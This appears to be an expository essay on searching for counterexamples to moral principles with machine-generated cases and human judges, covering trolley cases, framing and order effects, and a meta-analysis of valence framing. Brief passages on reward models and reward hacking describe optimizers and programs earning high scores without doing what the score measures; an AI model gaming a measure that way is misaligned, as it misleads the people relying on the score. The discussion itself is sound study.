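# Searching for counterexamples to moral principles when human intuition is the judge

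## How a moral principle is tested by cases, and what automated search adds

Moral philosophers often test a general claim about right and wrong by working out what it implies in a particular situation, usually an imaginary one, and asking whether that answer is right. If the answer looks plainly wrong, the situation is a counterexample and counts against the claim. This is the method of cases. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, point to an early example in the first book of Plato's *Republic*, where Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back one's debts. Socrates asks about someone who lends you a weapon while sane and wants it back after going mad. Returning the weapon would pay the debt, but it hardly seems just.

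Philosophers also use this method outside ethics. The worked example in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) is John Searle's Chinese Room, an imagined scene that Searle used in 1980 to argue against the view that computers could already understand language. But ethics relies on the method unusually heavily, because there is little else to test a moral claim against.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write hundreds of thousands of imaginary situations. A machine could therefore search for counterexamples to moral principles while people judge the cases it finds. The search might find real faults in the principles, or only descriptions that lead people to reject the principles' verdicts.

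Here, a *principle* is a general moral claim precise enough to give an answer about particular cases. A *case* is a described situation, real or imagined. A *verdict* is an answer about what is right or wrong in a case, given without deriving it from a theory. A *judge* is the person, panel or model that gives the verdict.

### The argument and its premises

Under the save-the-most principle, one ought always to do whatever leaves the most people alive. This principle can be tested on two cases from a family that the philosopher Philippa Foot began in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later extended. In Switch, a runaway train is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Push, there is no side track, but the bystander is on a bridge next to a heavy man whose body would stop the train if the bystander pushed him in front of it. Fränken,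 Gandhi and colleagues (2024) note in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* that philosophers devised such cases because the major moral theories imply different answers to them.

The save-the-most principle gives the same answer both times, since one death against five is the same sum. The argument against it runs:

1. If the save-the-most principle is true, the bystander in Push ought to push the man.
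2. It is not true that the bystander ought to push the man.
3. So the save-the-most principle is false.

One case where the principle gives the wrong answer is enough to refute it, however many it gets right, because the principle contains the word "always".

The first premise can be checked by counting. The second rests on a moral verdict, and *When killing the heavy man seems right* reports that most people do not think it would be morally right to push. The usual defence of treating such verdicts as evidence compares moral judgment to grammar. A native speaker can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks, and perhaps a decent person can likewise see that an act is wrong before having any theory of wrongness. But the comparison may not hold, since people have been confidently mistaken about morality before.

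A defender of the principle can therefore deny the second premise, granting that pushing feels terrible but holding that one ought to do it anyway. Or the defender can amend the principle (save the most people, but never by using someone's body as a tool) and wait for the next counterexample. The defender can also attack the first premise, since a real train might not stop for a heavy man. Push includes the stipulation that he *will* stop the train, but readers do not always accept it. Wright (2023), in *Thought Experiments in the Law*, observes that each reader may fill in a case with private details, often without noticing, so that a group apparently discussing one case is really discussing several. Someone who quietly doubts that the man will stop the train, and says "don't push", has not rejected the save-the-most principle.

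### Turning the method into a search

Philosophers already adjust their cases to get a reaction. Wright's example is the ticking bomb, in which only torturing a captured terrorist will reveal where the bomb is. Wright says one can "tinker endlessly" with the case to press readers toward one response or another. Approval should drop if the torture victim is changed to the terrorist's innocent child, and recover if the torture is then reduced to sustained loud music.

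An automated search does the same thing with a program in place of the tinkerer. Designs could differ, but the basic loop would go like this:

1. Someone states the principle and a way to read off its answer. For the save-the-most principle, that means listing the options and counting survivors.
2. A generator, in practice a language model, writes a batch of cases.
3. Judges read each case and score how strongly they reject the principle's answer.
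4. The program keeps the highest-scoring cases and steers the generator toward more like them, either by asking it for variations on the winners or by training it further on them.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the scores stop rising or the money runs out. The top case is the proposed counterexample.

Step 3 turns a verdict into a number, which psychologists do routinely. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants rated whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five, in Switch and in a version of Push, from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). To use such ratings in a search, one would flip the scale. If *n* judges read case *c*, and judge *j* gives the sacrifice a rating of *r<sub>j</sub>(c)*, then

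score(*c*) = 7 − (1/*n*) Σ *r<sub>j</sub>(c)*

which is 6 when everyone is sure the principle's answer is wrong and 1 when everyone is sure it is right.

A search that asks judges whether an act is "appropriate" can miss counterexamples to the save-the-most principle, because the principle is about what one *ought* to do. Someone who thinks pushing is allowed but optional disagrees with the principle just as much as someone who thinks it is murder, yet could truthfully answer "appropriate". Similarly, anyone who thinks the bystander in Switch may divert the train but doesn't have to has found a counterexample in a case that is supposed to support the principle.

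The bigger practical problem is the human labour of rating cases. Fränken and colleagues needed 100 participants to collect 20 ratings for each of 80 test items. At 20 ratings per case, a search through 100,000 cases would need two million ratings. The obvious way to reduce this work is to collect verdicts on a sample and train a model to predict the rest.

Chatbot developers do something very similar. They ask people to rate or compare a sample of a chatbot's answers, train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those judgments, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model tends to be fairly accurate on text like the text people rated. On other text, its predictions are less reliable, and some are too high. Someone picking answers at random would rarely find these overrated answers. An optimizer, meaning any procedure that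 looks for the highest score it can get, finds them all the time, even with no intention to cheat, because an answer can reach the top by being good or by being overrated, and overrated answers are often easier to find.

Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, ran a loop of roughly this kind on moral material. They used a language model to write contexts that make an everyday action more or less acceptable, such as setting a fire "at a BBQ" or "to get revenge". Crowdworkers rated a sample of these contexts for quality, and the researchers trained a critic to predict the ratings. They then used the critic to filter a generator's output, trained the generator on whatever passed, and repeated the process. The share of contexts that passed the critic rose from 53% for the original model to 86% for the final one, while the share that human raters approved rose from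 56% to 71%.

That is a success, since people liked the final contexts better. But approval from the critic and the human raters started about level and ended 15 points apart, so more than half of the critic's apparent gain was missing from the ratings of the people it was meant to stand in for. In the first round, human approval even fell, to 54%, while the critic's rose to 68%. The researchers were also moving to a much smaller generator at that point, which may explain the drop.

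In that experiment, human opinion was the standard and the critic was the *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what one wants to know. In a search for counterexamples to a moral principle, human opinion is also a proxy, because one wants to know whether the principle's answer is wrong but can only measure whether people reject it. Replacing the reward model with real people removes the error in predicting their judgments, but those judgments can still be mistaken about the principle.

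Suppose the generator produces two new versions of Push. In the first, the bystander promised the heavy man minutes earlier to keep him safe on the bridge. In the second, there is no promise, but the man is carrying a warm loaf of bread home to his daughter, and the text describes its smell at length. Suppose each change raises the score by a full point. Only the promise is the sort of thing that could make pushing wrong, but the program selects by score alone, so it would generate more cases from both. If sensory detail raised scores more easily than morally relevant changes did, then after enough rounds most of the cases would rely on sensory detail.

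How likely this is depends on the judges, particularly on how much irrelevant material sways them compared with relevant material. Automated search may help. Philosophers have studied a small set of trolley cases intensively, and a generator might find combinations of circumstances that nobody has considered. A principle that survived 100,000 cases designed to refute it would also deserve more trust than one tested only on Switch and Push.

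### Why a counterexample in mathematics is different

Mathematicians use the same argument with a much firmer second premise. A conjecture makes a claim about all objects of some kind, so a single object that violates the claim disproves it. Machines are now good at finding such objects. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open mathematics problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of counterexamples among them at 78, about a fifth.

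A mathematical counterexample holds whether or not anyone finds it persuasive. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a small example. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check. By Fermat's Last Theorem, *aⁿ + bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. The post gives a version in code that looks right but lets the numbers be zero. That version is false, however the counterexample is described, because the two sides are equal when *a*, *b* and *c* are 0 and *n* is 3.

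People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. Ethics is similar. Taken literally, "whatever leaves the most people alive" might oblige everyone to have as many children as possible, since a birth adds to the count just as a rescue does. A search would probably find this counterexample quickly. It would refute the principle as worded, but not what most people who assert it mean, so the principle needs to be worded more carefully.

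But once the statement is right, a mathematician can often leave the rest to a program. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a collection of open problems chosen because nobody knew a solution when Epoch posed them, yet a program can check any proposed solution. One of them asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Such a grid is very hard to find, but a program can check one by comparing its rows.

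No such program exists for Push. A computer can confirm the first premise, that pushing leaves more people alive. To confirm the second, that one ought not to push, it would need a moral theory, and the test would then show only that two theories disagree. The second premise therefore rests on the verdict, and a machine searching for high scores is optimizing the part of the argument that no one can check independently.

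### How much of the loop exists

Nobody appears to have published a search for counterexamples to a stated moral principle that uses human verdicts as the score for guiding the case generator. Most of the parts of such a search are available separately.

Generating cases is the easy part. Fränken and colleagues used GPT-4 to fill in templates and got 400 test items from 50 scenarios, but they did not feed the human ratings back to the generator. Two other projects started from stated principles, though neither searched for counterexamples to them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 39 moral principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice* and had models write dilemmas from them, to test whether long conversations shift a model's opinions. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) assembled 60 scenarios around three rules (do not kill,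 do not deceive, do not break the law) for a study of human judgments.

Researchers have also steered generated cases toward a chosen effect, with models doing any judging. *MoReBench* (2025) instructs a model to rewrite dilemmas to make them very hard to decide, adding conflicting loyalties and time pressure. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) kept a generated dilemma only if three model judges disagreed about it strongly enough.

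The largest effort of this sort gives some support to the optimists. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested the written principles that AI companies give their models. They generated more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict, then measured how far the answers of twelve models diverged. All five OpenAI models they tested fell short of OpenAI's own published principles on 9.7% of the high-divergence requests, against 0.7% of the low-divergence ones. Reading through high-divergence requests also revealed principles that contradict each other. So selecting cases by a crude score can expose real defects in a set of principles. But contradiction and vagueness can be found without knowing what is right, and models, not people, decided whether an answer complied.

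Drucker and Mahowald's experiment comes closest to the full loop. One copy of a model attacks a definition with a counterexample, another copy repairs the definition, and the two steps repeat. The experiment covers 20 concepts, including lying, consenting and forgiving, but it tests definitions rather than moral principles, and no scores guide the attacks. Five people with philosophical training (the two authors and three graduate students) rated 60 of the counterexamples and accepted 32% on average. Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model that also produced the counterexamples, accepted 60% of the same set. Individual raters and the model disagreed 108 times, and in 96 of those cases the model accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

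## What separates a genuine refutation from a spurious rejection

Drucker and Mahowald's raters often turned down counterexamples that the model accepted. A search for counterexamples to moral principles would raise similar disputes, and settling them requires a standard for when a rejection counts against the principle.

In a *genuine refutation*, the principle gives the wrong answer and the judges reject that answer for a reason that bears on whether it is right. In a *spurious rejection*, something irrelevant to whether the answer is right causes the judges to reject it. If the bystander's promise to the heavy man really does make it wrong to push him, judges who reject pushing because of the promise have found a genuine refutation of the save-the-most principle, while a rejection caused by the smell of his bread is still spurious.

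Some rejections are neither genuine refutations nor spurious. Suppose pushing is right because five lives outweigh a broken promise, but the judges weigh the two and conclude that pushing is wrong. They responded to something relevant and made an ordinary moral mistake.

Now suppose pushing is wrong, but the judges reject it only because of the bread. The save-the-most principle is false, yet the rejection is still spurious, because the bread would have swayed them just as much if pushing had been right. Calling a rejection spurious therefore removes it from the evidence against the principle but doesn't show that the principle is true.

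A rejection can also have more than one cause. If a version of Push contains both the promise and the bread, one can delete the bread and ask again. Some judges may still say "don't push" while others change their minds. The rejection was then spurious only for those who changed their minds, and an average score would not show the split. Asking judges for their reasons may not help much, because someone can respond to the promise without being able to say so, or mention the promise when the bread influenced them.

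### How a rejection can be spurious

A *frame* is a way of presenting a case, such as its wording or its place in a series, that can change while the morally relevant facts stay the same. In Switch, for example, the bystander's pull of the lever can be worded as "save the five" or "kill the one". According to *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014), a person's belief is *determined by a frame* if and only if that person would have formed a belief inconsistent with the actual one "had nothing but the frame changed".

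Having a verdict determined by the frame is a stricter condition than being open to framing effects. If a wording moves a few people in a hundred, everyone who reads it is exposed to the effect, but it determines only a few verdicts. Demaree-Cotton estimates the share of verdicts determined by the frame by comparing groups. Suppose 90% of judges reject a principle's answer under one wording and 20% under another. We would expect 70 of every 100 judges to switch if the wording switched, so a randomly chosen judge's verdict has a 70% chance of being determined by the frame.

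The chance that the wording determined someone's answer is higher for people who gave the answer their wording favours. Of the 90 who reject under the first wording, 20 would have rejected anyway (assuming the wording pushes nobody the other way), so the wording determines 70 of the 90 rejections, or 78%. Demaree-Cotton uses the average because people outside a laboratory rarely know which wording they are facing. That reasoning fails for an automated search, which would choose the first wording because it produces more rejections.

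People can also reject a principle because of an irrelevant feature of the situation itself. The bread is an invented example, but the philosopher Peter Unger argued that real verdicts follow rules nearly as strange. *Revisionary Intuitionism* (Huemer, 2008) lists several. People find it harder to justify moving a person into an object than moving the object into the person, and harder to justify setting a resting object in motion than speeding up a moving one. If Unger is right, pushing the heavy man should look a little better when he is already walking towards the edge, though that hardly seems to matter morally.

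Judges may also add facts that the case does not state, as Wright warned. Josh Turkewitz, discussing the philosopher Timothy Williamson's work, describes a related difficulty called the problem of deviance, in which a situation can fit the description of a counterexample without being one. According to an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logic still holds, because a claim about all cases fails if even one possible situation breaks it, whatever other situations fit the same description.

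A rejection refutes a moral principle only if the judge is imagining a situation in which the principle gives the wrong answer. Someone who says "don't push" because they doubt the heavy man would stop the train can still accept the save-the-most principle. If they instead imagine that the heavy man is the bystander's father, and say "don't push" for that reason, they do disagree with the principle. They may have found a genuine counterexample, but in a different case from the one described.

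Finally, a proposed counterexample may be wrong about what the principle implies. Act utilitarianism judges each act by how much well-being it produces. Rule utilitarianism, as Mokriski (2020) defines it in *The Eligibility of Rule Utilitarianism*, permits any act allowed by the rules whose general adoption would produce the greatest expected well-being. A case in which breaking one promise does slightly more good than keeping it may count against act utilitarianism. It doesn't count against rule utilitarianism if the best rules tell people to keep their promises, as Mokriski thinks they would. Which rules are best depends on facts about human psychology that a short case rarely includes.

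Small differences in wording can have the same effect. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, point out that a single justified lie, told to a murderer looking for his victim, refutes "lying is always wrong" but not "lying is wrong". The second sentence allows exceptions, much as "snakes are venomous" is true although only 15% of snake species are. They argue that people often accept the "always" version because they mistake it for the one that allows exceptions. A search could therefore refute a principle that people had endorsed without refuting what they had good reason to believe.

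The British philosopher W. D. Ross made still weaker claims. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* describes them as claims only that certain facts count for or against an act. A case in which one ought, all things considered, to break a promise does not refute the claim that having made the promise is a reason to keep it.

### Disputes about what is relevant

Whether a rejection is spurious usually depends on which facts are morally relevant, and people disagree about that even in Push. Peter Singer, in *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics*, follows Unger in holding that people's verdicts on such cases depend on things "of no moral significance at all". Singer judges acts by their consequences, so he finds it puzzling that people would throw a switch but not push a man when the outcome is the same. But he grants that a Kantian can explain the difference by saying people have noticed that pushing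 uses the man as a means. Whether the usual verdict on Push is a spurious rejection or a genuine refutation therefore depends on whether Singer or the Kantian is right.

Singer offers a *debunking explanation*, an account of what caused a verdict that removes the reason to trust it. Bedke observes that such explanations need a premise about what is morally relevant. An experiment may show that physical contact changes people's verdicts, but not that physical contact is morally irrelevant. That premise comes from intuition, so the debunker has to trust some intuitions to dismiss others.

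Disputes also arise over changes that seem to affect only the wording. In a story by Bernard Williams, a traveller named Jim finds soldiers about to shoot a group of captives, and their captain offers to free the rest if Jim shoots one. Experimenters told some people the story with "Jim" as the traveller and told others the same story with "you" in his place. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong counts this as a change of frame, since swapping one person for another should not affect what morality requires.

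Demaree-Cotton disagrees. Readers know nothing about Jim but a great deal about themselves, so they can guess whether they could go through with the shooting, what they would intend by it, and how it would affect them afterwards. If any of these facts matters morally, the two groups judged different cases and could both be right.

Under the save-the-most principle, most of those facts are irrelevant. Whether the shot would succeed matters, because that affects how many people live, but guilt and motive don't. A defender of the principle could therefore classify the change from "Jim" to "you" as a change in framing and dismiss any resulting rejection as spurious. That would be circular, because the test was partly meant to check whether guilt and motive matter.

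The effect may not exist. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports a large online study that found no significant difference between the two perspectives among either philosophers or laypeople, and Bedke counts two failed replications in all. Demaree-Cotton's argument does not depend on the effect, because it is about how to interpret a difference if one turned up.

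Even the effect of the words "save" and "kill" is open to argument. In one of Horvath and Wiegmann's cases, Carl can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Some participants read that this would result in the five being saved, others that it would result in the fisherman being killed. A reader commenting on their article suggested that "killed" hints at an intention to kill. Acts done with that intention are usually bad, so reacting to the word may be sensible, even if it misleads here. Horvath and Wiegmann replied that nothing in the story suggests Carl wants the fisherman dead, and that anyone who supposes so has misread it. They also allowed that the reaction might be a good rule of thumb applied to the wrong case. On that account, the wording affects readers by leading them to assume an intention that isn't in the story.

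### The missing answer key

*Reward hacking* occurs when a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Engineers can measure it when they have another way to know the right answer. For example, if a program has learned to pass a fixed set of software tests without doing its job, trying it on new inputs will reveal the failure.

We have no independent way to check moral verdicts. Robert Cummins made this point about intuitions in general, using a comparison that Weatherson (2003) reports in *What Good are Counterexamples?*. People could check Galileo's telescope before trusting what it showed of the moon, by pointing it at distant mountains on Earth and then going to look at the mountains. Nobody can check a moral verdict by going to look at an act's wrongness. Ernest Sosa replied that nobody can check perception as a whole either. But we can at least check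 sight against touch, as Weatherson says, and it is hard to see how to divide intuitions into kinds that we could check against each other.

A partial answer key built from cases that nearly everyone finds obvious, such as torturing a child for fun, could show which presentations lead judges astray, but judges are probably hardest to lead astray in those cases. Demaree-Cotton expects frames to have less effect where people hold strong opinions, and notes that most framing experiments use dilemmas in which the right answer is hard to see. A search for counterexamples to a serious moral principle would also spend much of its time on dilemmas. Wide agreement also doesn't guarantee that an answer in the key is right. Weatherson mentions that slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years.

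Inconsistency between verdicts can reveal an error even when we don't know which verdict is correct. Demaree-Cotton argues that someone who judges that diverting the train is wrong is committed to the same verdict on every case with no morally relevant difference, including the same case read aloud in a Scottish accent. If that person would call the act wrong when it is described with "kill" but not when it is described with "save", one of the two verdicts must be mistaken.

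If people's verdict on a case changes with its wording, they are wrong under at least one wording, but we can't tell which from the inconsistency alone. Someone defending the save-the-most principle will say that the word "kill" frightened people into the wrong verdict, while a critic can say that "save" made them overlook the man who dies. A supposedly neutral wording would not settle the matter, because people might be wrong under that one too. The inconsistency therefore makes the verdict poor evidence for either side. Even a consistent verdict could be a prejudice that persists however the case is worded.

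This test also works only where both sides agree that two presentations are equivalent. Different verdicts on Push with and without the bread are inconsistent only if the bread is morally irrelevant. Nobody would dispute that it is, but people do dispute whether the difference between "Jim" and "you" is morally irrelevant.

### What verdicts are evidence of

Whether a machine could exploit human judges in the first place depends on what their verdicts are supposed to be evidence of.

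Intuitionists treat moral intuitions as evidence about moral facts. In the version Bedke discusses at most length, an intuition is a *seeming*, a state in which something appears true whether or not you believe it. A stick half in water looks bent to people who know it is straight, and pushing the heavy man may seem wrong to a utilitarian who believes it is right. According to a principle due to Huemer, if you believe something because it seems true to you, your belief is justified unless something defeats the justification, such as a reason to think the appearance is misleading.

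Huemer is also a moral realist, so he holds that an act can be permissible no matter how many people have the intuition that it is wrong. He warns of "moral illusions", which he compares to optical ones. On this view, a search could exploit the judges' intuitions by systematically producing moral illusions, and even a unanimous panel could be wrong.

Judges who mistakenly reject a principle might still be justified in doing so. Bedke notes that, by Huemer's principle, even someone deceived by an evil demon is justified in believing what seems true. The same would apply to a judge who knows nothing about where the case came from. But a judge who learns that a program chose the case from 100,000 candidates for its power to make people reject the principle may well have a reason to distrust their intuition. Introspection is unlikely to settle whether the intuition is correct, because true and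 false intuitions can feel the same.

Huemer responds to bias by giving less weight to the intuitions most prone to it and still relying on the rest. This could protect a principle from many machine-generated cases. It is therefore important to know beforehand which intuitions are prone to bias, since otherwise one could discount any inconvenient verdict.

Other people see verdicts as a guide to their own commitments. Another reader of Horvath and Wiegmann's article, for example, doubted that intuitions are evidence of moral truth but valued thought experiments because they help people to be consistent. On this view, refuting the save-the-most principle would mean showing someone that they do not really accept it. The refutation would hold for that person, but not for a utilitarian who has thought about Push for years and still favours pushing.

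Exploitation remains possible on this view, since people can be wrong about what they are committed to. Horvath and Wiegmann argue in their side of the exchange that a bias may keep people from recognizing their actual commitments. A judge is exploited when they reject an answer that their own settled views support. This view provides more to check a verdict against than the realist view does, because one can compare the verdict with the judge's other verdicts and ask which of them the judge would give up. But commitments can conflict, and judges may not have decided between them until the case forces them to.

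Other views hold that moral truth consists in what suitably idealized judges, typically well informed and clear-thinking, would endorse. On these views, such judges cannot be wrong about morality, so a rejection they would share refutes the principle by definition. The search would exploit its human judges if it elicited rejections that ideal judges would not share, perhaps because the people answering were tired, had misread the case, or had been swayed by the word "kill".

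The size of that gap depends on how one describes the ideal. If even ideal judges would reach different verdicts after meeting the same cases in a different order, there may be no fact about what they would endorse. Defining moral truth as whatever people actually judge would remove the gap, and no search could then exploit people. But it would also mean that rewriting Switch with "kill" in place of "save" could make it wrong to divert the train.

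Some philosophers deny that moral judgments are true or false. Demaree-Cotton, citing Sinnott-Armstrong, says they can still consider a way of forming moral judgments unacceptable if its answers change with the wording, even if they would not call those answers errors.

### When a good theory outweighs a verdict

Even when there is no sign of manipulation, it may be more reasonable to keep the principle and reject the verdict. Weatherson argues for this using an example from the theory of knowledge. Philosophers once widely held that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases that seem to show otherwise, and Turri gives a similar one in *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*. Mary sees a man in her husband's chair and concludes that her husband is home. The man is her husband's brother, but her husband is asleep in another chair, out of her sight. Her belief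 is true and justified, yet she doesn't seem to know it.

Most philosophers gave up the theory, but Weatherson thinks they may have done so too quickly. Conflict with intuition counts against a theory, but it is only one of four considerations. A theory should also avoid unacceptable general consequences, pick out something important in terms that are themselves important, and be simple. People once thought whales were fish, and they changed their minds when they had a better classification. In the same way, a simple and systematic theory of knowledge might give us reason to revise our intuition about Mary.

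Weatherson finds ethicists more careful than epistemologists because they rarely reject utilitarianism immediately over a single unwelcome verdict. The save-the-most principle is simple, but a defender who replies that most people are wrong about Push would have a stronger case with an explanation of why they are wrong. Ichikawa, in *Explaining Away Intuitions*, cautions that such an explanation is harder to give than philosophers often suppose, but also less important.

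Weatherson's point is about how confident we should be that an apparent counterexample is real. He allows a theory to overturn some intuitions but not most, so the number of conflicts with intuition matters, and a search would make them hard to count. Ten thousand variations on Push might all rest on the same objection to using a person's body, and would then be closer to one conflict than to ten thousand. Weatherson also reports that many people give less weight to far-fetched cases, and a search that keeps only the strongest rejections might produce many such cases.

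Turri objects that Weatherson compares the old theory with the wrong alternative. One can keep justified true belief and add a condition that excludes cases like Mary's, for example that no further fact undermines the justification. The repaired theory is slightly less simple, but it fits the intuitions better and connects knowledge with one more important concept. Turri argues that this makes it the better theory by Weatherson's own criteria. Lerner and Leslie similarly argue that, unless there is independent reason to doubt the verdicts, one should prefer the amended moral principle that accommodates more of them. That favours the save-the-most principle with the ban on using someone's body as a tool.

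A single amendment of this kind adds little complexity to a theory, but a long search could lead to hundreds. Mokriski shows what happens when a theory inspired by Ross is amended to fit every intuitive exception. The definition of a permissible act becomes a long formula with separate weights for different goods and relationships, and lists of exceptions to each constraint. Many of its numbers are arbitrary, since a slightly different threshold would fit the intuitions about as well. So Turri's objection is strongest against the first few counterexamples and weakens as the amendments accumulate.

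The preference for simplicity also needs a justification. Weatherson justifies it with a theory of meaning on which a word refers to whatever best combines fitting how people use the word with being a simple, unified kind of thing. The theory explains how "fish" could exclude whales even when everybody called whales fish. Mokriski applies it to "morally permissible", but only on the assumption that moral properties are natural ones, such as maximizing happiness. If permissibility is instead a fundamental property in its own right, as many intuitionists believe, or consists in what an idealized judge would endorse, this argument gives no advantage to simple moral principles over complicated ones.

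## How far wording, order and added options move moral verdicts

People who want to keep the save-the-most principle have a quicker reply to Push than an appeal to simplicity. They can argue that verdicts on trolley cases are too unreliable to refute anything, because they change with the wording and order of the cases.

### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong worked this thought into an argument in 2008. Demaree-Cotton sets it out in five steps, which in simpler words are:

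1. If people form moral intuitions under conditions that make them unreliable, and ought to know it, those intuitions need inferential confirmation before they are justified.
2. Where framing effects can sway moral intuitions, the intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects can sway moral intuitions in many situations.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So in many situations, moral intuitions are not justified unless people confirm them inferentially.

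The standard in the first premise is inferential confirmation, which means supporting an intuition with something else one believes, such as an argument or a well-supported theory. Similarly, someone who learns that their kitchen scale gives different weights for the same object in different parts of the room should check it against another scale before trusting it again.

The second premise rests on the inconsistency between verdicts under the "kill" and "save" wordings, at least one of which must be mistaken. The third premise is about experimental results. In a 1996 experiment, for example, Petrinovich and O'Neill found that people agreed more readily to divert the train under the "save" wording. The fourth premise is that people who rely on moral intuitions have no excuse for ignoring these results.

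If the argument works, intuitionists are wrong to say that moral intuitions can be justified without inference. Searching for counterexamples would also lose much of its point. The judgment that the bystander ought not to push would need a supporting argument before it could count as evidence, and a critic who had that argument could use it against the save-the-most principle without running a search.

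### How often a frame decides the verdict

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but not the second, because reliability depends on how likely a frame is to determine a verdict. On this account, the second premise should say that intuitions are unreliable when frames are *sufficiently likely* to determine them, and the third should say that frames are that likely to do so in many circumstances. Sinnott-Armstrong did not estimate this likelihood from the experiments, but he did say that a belief isn't justified if the believer ought to put the chance of error as high as 0.45.

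Demaree-Cotton gets an estimate by comparing groups in existing experiments. In one that Haidt and Baron published in 1996, Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda and knows that a third of the cars made that year break down at 50,000 miles. The buyer, Kathy, asks which year had the defect, and Nick lies. Participants rated how immoral the lie was when Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Half read the stranger version first, and half the friend version.

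When the stranger version came first, 88% of participants rated Nick's lie to a friend as worse than his lie to a stranger, compared with 66% when the friend version came first. From this difference, Demaree-Cotton estimates a 22% chance that the order determined a given participant's answer and a 78% chance that the answer would have been the same in either order.

The same calculation for the other studies with usable figures covers 30 significant framing effects in all. On average, 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same, with individual results ranging from 60% to 96%. Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think that 80% is good enough for a belief to count as justified until something defeats it. It is well above the 55% that Sinnott-Armstrong rejected. The average would have been higher if it had included comparisons that found no significant effect.

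A search program would look for individual counterexamples, though, not average effects. Three of the four lowest figures come from a 2012 study in which Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel showed people five trolley cases, starting with either the most or the least acceptable. In Switch, 32% said the agent shouldn't divert the train when the most acceptable case came first, and 68% said so when the least acceptable case came first. The order alone turned a majority for the save-the-most principle's answer into a majority against it. Only 25 people saw each order, so the exact figures are uncertain.

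Verdicts on Push hardly changed in that study (76% and 80% were against pushing), and Demaree-Cotton cites other experiments in which order changed verdicts on Switch but not on Push. Reading first about a man being pushed off a bridge seems to make people judge diverting a train more harshly. A program could therefore raise the rejection rate for Switch by showing judges a more disturbing case first.

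A search for counterexamples could also use several frames at once. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton considers this objection and replies that nobody had tested how frames combine.

The calculation also wrongly treats the difference between two groups as the chance that a random person's verdict depends on the frame, a mistake that McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) criticize in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. The difference is a net figure, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that in the Mazda experiment 34% of people would have called the lie to the friend worse only when the stranger came first, and 12% only when the friend came first. The groups would still have come out at 88% and 66%, but 46% of people would have had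 verdicts that depended on the order. The published percentages are consistent with any share from 22% to 46%, so between 54% and 78% of people would have given the same verdict in either order.

The low end of that range would be right only if many people reacted to the order in opposite ways, which seems unlikely. But the 80% is closer to a best case than to a neutral estimate.

### The size of the effect across many experiments

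McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. They looked only at *valence framing*, in which one group reads about an option's good results (lives saved) and another reads about the same option's bad results (lives lost). Their standard example is a problem Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, in which a disease threatens 600 people and participants choose between two programmes for fighting it. The first saves 200 people for certain. The second has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72% favoured the first programme. When the text said instead that 400 people would die under the first programme, 22% favoured it.

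To compare experiments that used different scales, McDonald and colleagues converted each result into Cohen's *d*, which for two separate groups is

*d* = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread out within the groups. If people rate an act from 1 to 6 and *s* is 1.5 points, a *d* of 0.5 means that the framing moves the average rating by three-quarters of a point. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

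For experiments that gave each group a different frame, the pooled effect was *d* = 0.50. This is probably too high, since small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, presumably because researchers or journals had not published them. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this with trim-and-fill, a method that adds hypothetical studies until the results are spread evenly around their average. Adding 93 studies reduced the effect to *d* = 0.22, which was still clearly different from zero and would be a third of a point on the six-point scale.

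They conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests, but the shifts they report aren't obviously larger. Suppose half of a group rejects an act under one frame and people's underlying attitudes follow a bell curve. A shift of 0.50 standard deviations would then raise the share who reject it to about 69%, and a shift of 0.22 would raise it to about 59%. These net changes of 19 and 9 points are no bigger than the 20 points on which Demaree-Cotton's 80% figure is based.

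It is also unclear how much of this applies to cases like Push. Of the 243 results that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 207 came from the disease problem or adaptations of it. In these, participants choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, and are usually asked which programme they favour. Demaree-Cotton had left out Tversky and Kahneman's experiment because favouring an option is different from judging it morally right.

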